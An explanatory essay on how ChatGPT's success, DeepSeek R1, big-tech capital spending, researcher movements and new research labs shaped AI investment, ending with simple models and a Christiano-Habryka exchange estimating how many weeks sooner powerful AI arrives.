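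*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that a growing share of the new companies sold AI products rather than only using AI to save costs, but it also notes that developing frontier systems takes investments that favor large existing companies. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) traced the whole increase in China to small companies, many of them in retail, business services and online platforms, while fewer large ones started up. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so the effect there probably came through publicity and the Chinese chatbots that followed.

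The new companies in all three studies are mostly customers of AI labs. They can add to frontier research by paying for models, which is again the effect on lab revenue, but few of them will ever train one. The method also can't measure the effect on the largest spenders, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, because it needs a comparison group that the event left largely unaffected, and none exists for them. For their spending, we can only look at timing and guess what they would have done otherwise.

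### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1 at first made investors expect less spending. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, released the model on January 20, 2025, and let anyone download it. On mathematics and science questions it roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best model on the market. It cost $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $60 for an early version of o1. DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying base model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, while outside estimates for GPT-4 were around $79 million. Taboga (2026) collects these figures in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* and adds that later analyses cast doubt on DeepSeek's own figures.

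Investors reasoned that labs would need far fewer chips if good models had become this cheap. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent from January 24 to January 27, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) noted. A leading index of chip shares lost 9.1 percent. Meta, which buys huge quantities of chips but sells none, gained 1.9 percent.

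Spending rose, although it had been expected to fall. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 76 percent more than a year earlier, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025). Google's parent, Alphabet, raised its spending forecast for the year from $75 billion to as much as $93 billion, *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* reported. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later. In China, Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten.

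Taboga's explanation is the Jevons paradox: when something becomes cheaper to use, people use so much more of it that total consumption of the underlying resource rises. If the price of a token falls to a tenth, total spending still rises if use grows more than tenfold. Weekly use on OpenRouter went from 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 came out to 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of the leading American labs' closed models grew almost fortyfold, even as their share of the total fell from 64 to 23 percent. But OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use, and part of this growth must come from the service becoming more popular.

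Whether R1 caused any of the new spending is much less clear. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers, on January 21, and Meta announced a budget of $60 to $65 billion on January 24. Both announcements came before the crash and too soon after R1's release to be a response to it. *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) explains in a February issue that big budgets cannot change quickly because permits, construction and power connections take years. Companies had therefore been preparing that year's spending well in advance. Alibaba's promise came a week after Xi Jinping met technology founders, including Alibaba's Jack Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, and a friendlier government may have influenced it as much as R1 did.

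Companies' changes to their spending plans during the year are better evidence. At the start of 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta together planned to spend roughly $240 billion, but they ended up spending about $298 billion, roughly a quarter more. R1 may have contributed by showing how much demand there was for models that reason step by step. But AI products were selling well in general, and nobody has separated R1's effect on spending from the effect of those sales.

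Governments mostly continued what they were already doing. Chinese authorities offered AI companies state-backed investment funds and vouchers for computing power, though Taboga cautions that one cannot tell how much this support contributed to any particular model's low price. Outside China, the most concrete responses were restrictions. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar measure in July.

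Rival labs can respond to a release much faster than anyone can build a data center. OpenAI announced o3-mini in December, planned to release it around the end of January, and did so on January 31, though *Brief analysis* describes it as a response to R1. Similarly, in July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a large open model close to the frontier. Opus 5 scored higher. No lab can train a frontier model in a few days, so a response that quick might bring forward the launch of a finished model, and perhaps shorten its testing, but the research behind the model was already done.

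Kimi K3 also shows that one lab's success can take money away from others. It was not especially cheap, and Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6 percent. Shares in two other Chinese labs with similar products fell much further, Z.ai's by 35 percent and MiniMax's by 17 percent. At that price, Z.ai would have had to sell about 50 percent more shares to raise the same amount. Taboga does not claim that the releases caused either set of price changes, since companies were publishing quarterly results both times, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip shares and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

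### Capital expenditure since 2021

| Capital expenditure, $ billion | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61 | 25 | 19 | 23 | 127 |
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 31 | 25 | 151 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 41 | 155 |
| 2024 | 84 | 53 | 39 | 76 | 251 |
| 2025 | 135 | 92 | 72 | 118 | 416 |
| 2026 (company forecasts) | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The first two rows come from the companies' accounts and count only cash purchases. The rows for 2023 to 2025 use the totals and growth rates in Platformonomics and its *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Those totals also include equipment on long leases. Counting only cash, the 2023 total was about $147 billion, slightly less than in 2022. The forecasts are from October 2026. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) both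 give the same range. In the third quarter alone, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year before.

How much this spending breaks with the past depends on what one thinks would have happened without the AI boom. *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (Axios, 2026) put the four companies' spending a decade earlier at $31 billion. It then grew about 30 percent a year to reach $151 billion in 2022. At that pace it would have reached about $330 billion in 2025 and $430 billion in 2026. Axios, which used a narrower count than Platformonomics, reported $359 billion for 2025 and around $650 billion expected for 2026. Spending was therefore only a little above the old trend in 2025, but was expected to be about 50 percent above it in 2026.

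But the old trend may overstate what the companies would have spent without the AI boom. Amazon built many warehouses during the pandemic, and the dip in 2023 suggests that the companies were ready to slow down. The boom accounts for more than three-quarters of the 2026 figure if spending would otherwise have stayed at $150 billion a year, and about a third if it would have kept growing at 30 percent. ChatGPT's share must be smaller in either case, because it was one of many products and models in the boom. Epoch AI calculates that spending by these four companies and Oracle grew 72 percent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. That is a fair measure of the boom's speed, but it makes the break from the earlier trend look sharper because it starts near the low point.

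Interest rates explain little over the whole period. The Federal Reserve's target was 3.75 to 4 percent on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and EconoTimes reported the same range in late October 2026.

These sums are also a poor measure of how much frontier research gained. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery trucks, and all four companies use their data centers for ordinary business such as search, advertising and cloud storage. None of them publishes the share that goes to AI, let alone to training new models. Prices have also risen. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106 percent more than in 2025, while shipments of AI servers grow by 32 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Newer servers are more powerful, so computing capacity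 grows faster than the number of machines. But part of the extra money goes to higher prices for memory and other scarce components, which these same buyers are driving up.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Until 2025, the four companies could pay for their data centers with profits from older businesses, and nervous investors had little power to stop them. That changed in 2026. Their combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, was $62 billion over the year to September, 70 percent less than over the year before. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building.

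Investors became more cautious at about the same time. On November 5, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October high, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026). An index of chip shares lost about a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) described worries about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. Investors also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

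The autumn 2026 sell-off came while models were improving about as fast as ever. Google released four new models in the seven weeks to November 18, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked one of them first in the world when it came out. In January 2025, investors had sold chip shares because a model was surprisingly good and cheap. Better AI evidently isn't enough to attract money, since investors also have to believe that somebody will earn a return on it. The autumn selling could have been investors following one another or a sober reaction to shrinking cash flow.

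Spending plans had hardly changed by the end of October. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late, and the companies indicated that they would spend much more in 2027. But they made these forecasts a week before the worst day of the sell-off. The companies also can't cut back quickly. Fitzgerald lists $924 billion in future purchase commitments for Google alone at the end of September, plus $152 billion in leases and other obligations. Labs that depend on new investors have less protection, and OpenAI was already struggling to complete its funding round.

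## How researchers move after a success

Money speeds up frontier research only if a lab can find people who know how to use it. Investors can double a lab's budget in a week, but researchers take years to train, so a growing lab mostly has to hire people who already work elsewhere, whether in universities, other fields or competing labs. A successful lab's own staff may also leave to start companies. Only people who join from outside frontier research add to the number doing it, although a move between labs, such as from OpenAI to Meta, can still matter.

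### From universities to companies

Companies were outbidding universities long before ChatGPT. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a University of Chicago working paper, links academic publications to US Census employment records and follows 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. As the gap grew, researchers increasingly gathered in large, established companies. Those who left for industry published less and patented more, so their employers gained more than the wider field did.

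Universities have also nearly stopped producing leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia.

Figures for the United States and Canada show no sign that the boom after ChatGPT pulled more new AI PhDs into companies. The number of new AI PhDs rose 22 percent from 2022 to 2024, and Stanford HAI found that all of the growth went to academia. Industry's share fell from 77 percent to 62.75 percent, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026), a commentary on the Stanford report, so industry took about the same number of new PhDs in both years. Most of the 2024 graduates began their doctorates before ChatGPT existed, so its release can't explain why there were more of them, but they chose their first jobs during the boom.

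Labs can also recruit experienced people who work on other kinds of AI. Stanford HAI puts the number of leading AI authors and inventors in the United States at 220,520, and medicine and computer vision are among the most common specialties worldwide. A lab that hires from this group adds to frontier research without waiting for anyone to graduate. Its survey doesn't count how many have made that switch.

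Fewer of these people are moving to the United States, where most of the leading labs are. Arrivals minus departures fell from 324.6 at the 2022 peak to 26.0 in 2025, measured as a 12-month rolling average that leaves out talent in China. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) attributes the decline to cuts in federal science funding, less hiring by big companies, and other countries' efforts to build AI at home. The decline began in late 2022, just as ChatGPT came out, so the release did not bring a lasting wave of researchers into the country.

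### Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up by hiring its competitors' staff. It has produced more notable models since 2014 than any company except Google, but it produced only three in 2025, compared with OpenAI's 19. *Meta Is Reportedly Offering Up to Nine-Figure Pay for Researchers* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was personally recruiting a team of about 50 to work on AI that surpasses people in every respect, and that the pay packages ranged from seven to nine figures.

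Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub (Fortune, 2025). In late June, Meta hired four OpenAI researchers on a single Friday. Particle.news' *Meta’s Superintelligence Labs Launches With 11 Senior AI Researchers* reported at least 11 senior hires from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind when the group started.

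The pay figures come from press reports, and Meta disputes them. The Decoder (2025) reported that Wired's sources described packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and said that at least ten such offers went to OpenAI employees. Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on language models, reportedly got more than $200 million. A Meta spokesman called such reports false, and the company's chief technology officer told staff that only a small number of leadership roles commanded a premium, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. OpenAI raised its own pay anyway. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* noted that other companies hired people back from Meta and from each other.

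These sums are less surprising given how much labs spend on chips. Even if Meta had paid all 50 people $300 million each over four years, which it almost certainly didn't, the cost would have been $3.75 billion a year, or about 5 percent of its capital expenditure in 2025. A lab with tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment gains a lot from anyone who can get slightly better results out of it, so heavy spending on chips also pushes up researchers' pay.

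Most of the people in this contest were already working on advanced AI, so part of the money went to paying the same researchers more, much as labs bidding for scarce chips can drive up prices without getting more chips made.

### Researchers who start their own labs

Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, and by late 2026 it was selling more than OpenAI. When researchers leave to start a company, they can add a competitor at the frontier, and in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, adding a competitor raises the risk.

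Success is only one reason researchers leave. Kanetkar's *AI labs are fragmenting because of ego clashes and commercial pressures* also lists philosophical disagreements. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 after a failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. But after ChatGPT, people who left could raise far more money. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 research-led startups that raised $40 billion in three years. Radical Ventures invests in such companies.

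FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026) forecasts when six of the best known will first have a frontier model:

| Company | Founder and previous employer | Founded | Money raised | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | June 2024 | about $8 billion | April 2031 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, Google DeepMind | March 2024 | about $4.6 billion | October 2031 |
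| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, OpenAI | February 2025 | over $2 billion | January 2032 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, Google DeepMind | late 2025 | $1.1 billion | October 2036 |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Google | August 2026 | first round still open | January 2038 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Meta | late 2025 | about $1 billion | June 2039 |

The dates are very uncertain. The forecast for Safe Superintelligence ranges from November 2027 to July 2039. The difference in resources is easier to judge. All six together have raised about $17 billion, roughly a quarter of what Anthropic raised in May 2026 alone.

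### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars without selling or publishing anything. Sutskever and his two co-founders promised to release nothing before their only product, a safe AI far beyond human ability. They raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in September 2024, and another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation in April 2025. Even investors had seen little of the research, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*.

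Nvidia also invested in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) did not give the amount, which FutureSearch puts at $5 billion. Nvidia said that the deal would increase the startup's computing power tenfold and that it had obtained rare access to the startup's research before investing. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), the company still had no model, product or paper to show by November 25. It employs about 50 people, so its last known valuation comes to about $640 million per employee.

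A lab can therefore attract billions for frontier research while keeping everything it builds to itself, if investors believe in its people. But investors' belief in Sutskever came partly from his earlier successes. He had helped create AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012 that made neural networks popular, and later the GPT models behind ChatGPT. We can't tell how much investors would have offered if ChatGPT had flopped. Reputation alone has also raised far less money than Anthropic has raised with the help of booming sales.

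### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, took 20 colleagues with her. In July 2025 her company, which was about six months old and had no product, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. In *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2B Seed Round*, McKay called it the largest seed round in venture capital history. The valuation equals roughly $290 million for each of the company's 42 founding staff, close to the $300 million packages that Wired's sources had described at Meta.

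Zuckerberg reportedly offered about $1 billion for Thinking Machines. After Murati refused, Meta tried to recruit her staff one by one, according to The Next Web (2026). They turned the offers down at first, but co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, reportedly for $1.5 billion over six years. Five more people left within a week in January 2026, four of them for OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. By May, 13 of the 42 had left, including three of the six co-founders, according to a Business Insider count republished by News Controller (2026).

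If capital follows people, a company should find it harder to raise money when they leave, and there are signs that Thinking Machines did. Murati was seeking money at a $50 billion valuation when the January departures began, and her investors grew uneasy. FutureSearch puts the company's total funding at over $2 billion, hardly more than it had raised in its first round. However, Nvidia made what it called a significant investment in 2026 and agreed to supply at least a gigawatt of its next systems. Thinking Machines also grew to more than 150 people. It has hired more people from Meta than from any other employer, according to 4o4 AI's *Meta's Loss Is Thinking Machines' Gain*, and its new technology chief, Soumith Chintala, had spent 11 years there.

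Thinking Machines has since released a model called Inkling, which entered Artificial Analysis' ranking in thirteenth place, a respectable result for such a young company. So far, the founders' departure from OpenAI has created another capable developer, but one well short of the frontier.

### Fewer computer science students

In the spring of 2026, AI products were selling better than ever, but enrollment in computer and information science programs in the United States was 8.4 percent lower than a year before at four-year colleges and 11.2 percent lower at two-year colleges. These figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights Series* (2026).

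The programs were already shrinking in the fall of 2025. Their undergraduate enrollment at four-year colleges fell 8.1 percent to about 606,000, even as total enrollment in higher education grew, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center found that their graduate enrollment fell 14 percent.

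A successful AI product may discourage some students from entering computing by making them fear that AI will take entry-level programming jobs. Some students have only moved to related fields. *Fewer US College Students Major in CS* reports that engineering enrollment rose 7.3 percent in 2025, and that enrollment in data science and analytics has grown from a few hundred students in 2020 to more than 35,000. Many graduate students in US computing come from abroad, so visa rules may also explain part of the steeper fall in graduate enrollment.

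None of this will slow the leading labs soon. A student who chose another subject in 2026 would not have finished a computing degree until around 2030, or a doctorate until years later. Labs also hire very few of the hundreds of thousands of people who study computing. Those they hire are probably among the keenest, who may be the least likely to be put off. The fall in graduate enrollment matters more, because most research training happens in graduate school.

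### What a change of employer does

Whether a researcher's move speeds up the field depends partly on how much computing power the new employer has. Suppose that

research output = √(researchers × compute)

and that Lab A has 100 researchers with 100 units of compute, while Lab B has 100 researchers with 400. Their outputs are 100 and 200, or 300 together. If ten people move from A to B, the total rises to about 305, because each of them now has more compute to work with. If ten newcomers join B instead, and A loses nobody, it rises to about 310. Had the two labs started with equal compute, moving ten people would have slightly lowered the total.

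The formula is only an illustration, but it suggests that researchers who change labs speed up the field most when their new lab has spare chips, as Meta did in 2025. A founder who leaves OpenAI to start a company usually has far fewer chips, and may slow the field until a company like Nvidia makes up the shortfall.

People also take knowledge with them. A researcher who has seen which experiments failed at OpenAI can save a new employer from repeating them, even without copying any code. This mainly helps labs that are behind. It can narrow the leader's advantage and put more pressure on the leader to hurry, though it may not bring the next record-breaking model any closer. But the researcher's old team loses time, and new colleagues need months to learn to work together.

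Meta's hiring is the largest test of this so far, and after a year the company had not caught up. In August 2026, FutureSearch still named Meta, along with Google and xAI, among the companies that couldn't keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

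## How much sooner more money brings powerful AI

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, two people who worry about AI risk tried to estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive because of it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had led a language-model team at OpenAI, guessed 1 to 4 weeks. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, guessed 8 to 16 weeks. They were writing in the comments under a blog post, but they gave enough of their reasoning for others to check it.

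Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends his earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Christiano argued that RLHF still mattered little to AI companies' income, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by "a few days". The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

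### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka opened by claiming that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mostly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano found this unreasonable. He listed other things that had shaped AI investment, including the existence of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, and the surprising success of the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. If every such event got credit on that scale, he argued, the effects would total far more than the amount by which investment could have varied.

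He later pointed out a flaw in this argument, in defense of Habryka's estimate. Independent influences partly cancel out because some push investment up and others push it down, so one has to add the squares of their effects instead of the effects themselves. Suppose investment typically ends up $100 billion above or below what people expected. A hundred independent events could each have moved it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². One event could therefore have had a $10 billion effect even if many others mattered.

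Habryka also made a top-down estimate. He guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, about $100 billion of it in startups and new organizations and the rest inside companies like Google and Microsoft. The total might vary by half from year to year, and perhaps half of that variation depended on which products took off, so all products together would account for $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that, which he thought plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

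These totals removed much of the disagreement, because Christiano had not realized how broadly Habryka was counting. Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 percent of $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of that size. He guessed that it would bring AGI 1 to 2 weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He thought ChatGPT had also sped up AGI in other ways, and estimated that the whole release brought it 1 to 4 weeks closer.

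Habryka thought the money that followed ChatGPT would go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment, and gave each dollar of it 3 to 5 times the weight. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between labs, and expected the new money to attract more. A 5 percent chance that the release brought AGI a year closer, for example, would add about two and a half weeks to the average estimate.

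By the end, Christiano and Habryka roughly agreed about the amount of money, but they still disagreed about how much more a dollar counts when it is aimed at AGI and how likely a very large effect was. Christiano attributed this to a lasting difference in outlook, with him giving more weight to fundamentals and Habryka more to chance. Habryka was most concerned about the number of companies in the race, which an estimate in weeks only partly captures.

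### A simple model

Christiano gave no calculation for the step from 2 to 5 percent more investment to 1 to 2 weeks. The following formula gives a similar answer. It is only an illustration, and real research is unlikely to follow it closely. Suppose that

progress = a × ln(investment) + b × time

where ln is the natural logarithm, so that every doubling of investment adds the same amount of progress. The second term covers whatever would improve without more money, such as ideas from universities. If investment grows at a rate g, progress advances by a × g + b each year. A lasting rise in investment by a fraction f adds a × ln(1 + f), so any given level of capability arrives sooner by

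a × ln(1 + f) / (a × g + b) years.

Suppose g is 0.5 and half of progress comes from money. Investment then grows about 65 percent a year, and a × g equals b. A 2 percent rise in investment brings every later level forward by about 1 week, and a 5 percent rise by about 2.5 weeks. The effect is small because investment already grows 2 percent every two weeks, so a 2 percent rise puts spending just two weeks ahead of schedule. Since money drives half of progress, research gets one week ahead.

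Including Habryka's weighting means multiplying f by 4, the middle of the 3-to-5 range. The rises become 8 and 20 percent, and the estimated speedups become about 4 and 9.5 weeks. The upper estimate is within Habryka's range even without counting a small chance of a much larger race.

The weighting depends on how the share of new money that reaches frontier research compares with the share of all AI investment that does. If a fifth of all AI investment goes to frontier research, but three-fifths of the money that followed ChatGPT did, each of those dollars counts three times as much as an average one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's compute spending that year went to research. If the other labs were similar, less than a quarter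 of the world's AI compute went to frontier research, and a weight of 4 or more was possible. But a weight that high would require nearly all the new money to go to frontier research, and much of it paid for startups' products and for chips to serve customers, so Habryka's range looks somewhat high for 2025. It is easier to defend for 2023, when OpenAI had only about 100,000 H100 equivalents.

The time saved also depends on how fast spending is already growing. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. If all the relevant investment grew that fast, a rise of 2 to 5 percent would save only 4 to 10 days, because spending would soon have reached the higher level anyway.

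The assumption that money drives half of progress is harder to check. Earlier research estimated that training algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations from those years and surveyed others, but could explain only a gain of less than 100 times in small models. Much of the rest appears only at large scale, so developers need a lot of compute to benefit from it. This suggests that money drives some of the progress that seems to come from ideas alone. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds this kind of argument suggestive but calls the empirical evidence shaky. If money drove all progress, the model's estimates would double, to about 2 and 5 weeks.

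### One year of extra money

In the formula, progress depends only on current spending, so a one-year rise would have no effect after it ended. That understates the effect of research spending, because the results remain when the money stops. To allow for this, we can replace current investment with the total of all past investment. The long-run answers for a lasting rise stay the same, but a one-year rise matters less and less as later spending accumulates.

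| Rise in investment | Lasting rise | One-year rise, for a milestone at the end of that year | One-year rise, for a milestone four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 week | 3 days | 9 hours |
| 5% | 2.5 weeks | 7 days | 1 day |
| 8% | 4 weeks | 11 days | 1.5 days |
| 20% | 9.5 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 days |

This is close to Christiano's guess that a rise of 2 to 5 percent in a single year would bring powerful AI less than a week sooner. Spending did not fall back after 2023, but the figures for a lasting rise apply only if it also stayed above the level it would have reached without ChatGPT.

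### Money that would have come anyway

Christiano's main objection to the $10 billion was replaceability. He argued that ChatGPT had such an impact because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have noticed their mistake eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He therefore thought it better to ask how much money the release brought forward, and by how long.

GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Suppose the investment boom would have started then if ChatGPT had not been released. If ChatGPT moved all later investment 15 weeks earlier, and money drives half of progress, powerful AI arrives about 7 weeks sooner. But spending might soon have returned to the path it would have followed anyway, for instance because chip factories and power connections limited how fast it could grow. In that case, even a 50 percent rise in spending for 15 weeks would bring forward a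 milestone five years after ChatGPT's release by only about 2 days.

These figures differ by a factor of more than 20, although the release and the initial delay are the same in both. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises the similar question of whether a lab that stops doing larger training runs for a while catches up afterwards or continues at its old pace from where it stopped. It places the answer somewhere in between, but leaves open where. Christiano expected some catching up, since a delay would create an overhang.

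They also disagreed about whether somebody else would have made a similar product. Habryka pointed out that, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, no other lab focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system, although GPT-3 had been out for more than two years. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT and would have used RLHF or something equally good even without Christiano's earlier work. Habryka found this weak evidence, partly because concern about safety had also motivated Schulman, and wanted to see such work at organizations with fewer ties to Christiano.

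Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved so badly with some users in February 2023 that Habryka called it economically unviable. He believed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. Christiano thought that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves in the same way. One badly trained chatbot isn't enough to estimate how long a good one would have taken without RLHF, and it is weak evidence of how soon investors would have noticed what language models could do.

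### Training compute before and after ChatGPT

There is no clear sign in the data that labs began to increase the compute for their largest models faster after ChatGPT's release, as they might have if it had greatly sped up frontier research. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024. From February 2022 onward the factor was 4.4, but with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 11.8. Epoch AI also tried alternatives to steady growth for these models, including a sudden acceleration, and none fit the data reliably better.

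GPT-4 can distort a comparison of model growth before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 after ChatGPT but trained it in 2022, so the reaction to ChatGPT cannot have increased its size. If models are sorted by release date, Google's Minerva is the largest before ChatGPT, and growth appears to double, from 2.8 times a year between GPT-3 and Minerva to 5.6 times a year between Minerva and xAI's Grok 4. With GPT-4 as the dividing point, growth was 4.5 times a year before and 3.9 times a year after.

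The table compares estimates from Epoch AI's database with what the earlier growth rate would have produced. Compute is in trillions of trillions of operations.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | GPT-3 to GPT-4 trend, continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.31 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 50 | 63 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 350 | 390 |
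| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 210 | 400 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 690 |

All four later models are below the old trend. This counts against a very large effect, but we can't tell from it whether Christiano or Habryka was closer. If ChatGPT had made the whole series of models arrive 16 weeks earlier, the largest model at any given date would have used about 60 percent more compute. A shift of 2 weeks would have added 6 percent. GPT-4.5 used only about half the compute the trend predicts, so ordinary differences between models could hide either effect.

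The new money may have had an effect even though growth stayed steady, because keeping it steady had become very expensive. At the rate Cottier and colleagues found, the largest training run costs 14 times as much after three years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now puts the increase at 3.5 times a year, or 43 times over three years. Labs without large revenues or eager investors could hardly have kept this up, so ChatGPT may have helped to prevent a slowdown. However, part of the growth came from training for longer, which didn't require more chips. Epoch AI says longer training accounts for about a third of the scaling since 2018, and expects this source of growth to run out around 2027 because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense.

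The total supply of chips did grow unusually fast. According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power that chipmakers added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Growth in the largest training runs did not speed up in the same way, so many of the new chips must have gone to other uses, such as serving customers, smaller models and experiments. Labs use most of their research compute for experiments, so looking only at the size of the largest run can miss much of the effect of more money on frontier research.

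### What a slowdown in compute would do

More recent work instead estimates how long AI would take if compute grew more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR. A model has a 50 percent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

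In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute. After a short adjustment this gives

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

They then applied this to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending. Under that forecast, compute grows at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would reach a 50 percent time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than on the current trend. More demanding milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

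Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in compute. The time horizon rose with compute much as they had assumed, although it leveled off slightly at the highest levels of compute. If this leveling off is real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. Accounting for human researchers makes less difference. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would then grow about 45 percent more slowly instead of 50 percent.

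The main weakness is that compute and the time horizon rose steadily over the same years, as did many other things, such as the number of researchers. Two families of models are also a small sample. And the forecast excludes the possibility that AI researchers will improve algorithms so fast that a shortage of chips hardly matters. If they do, the delays could be much shorter.

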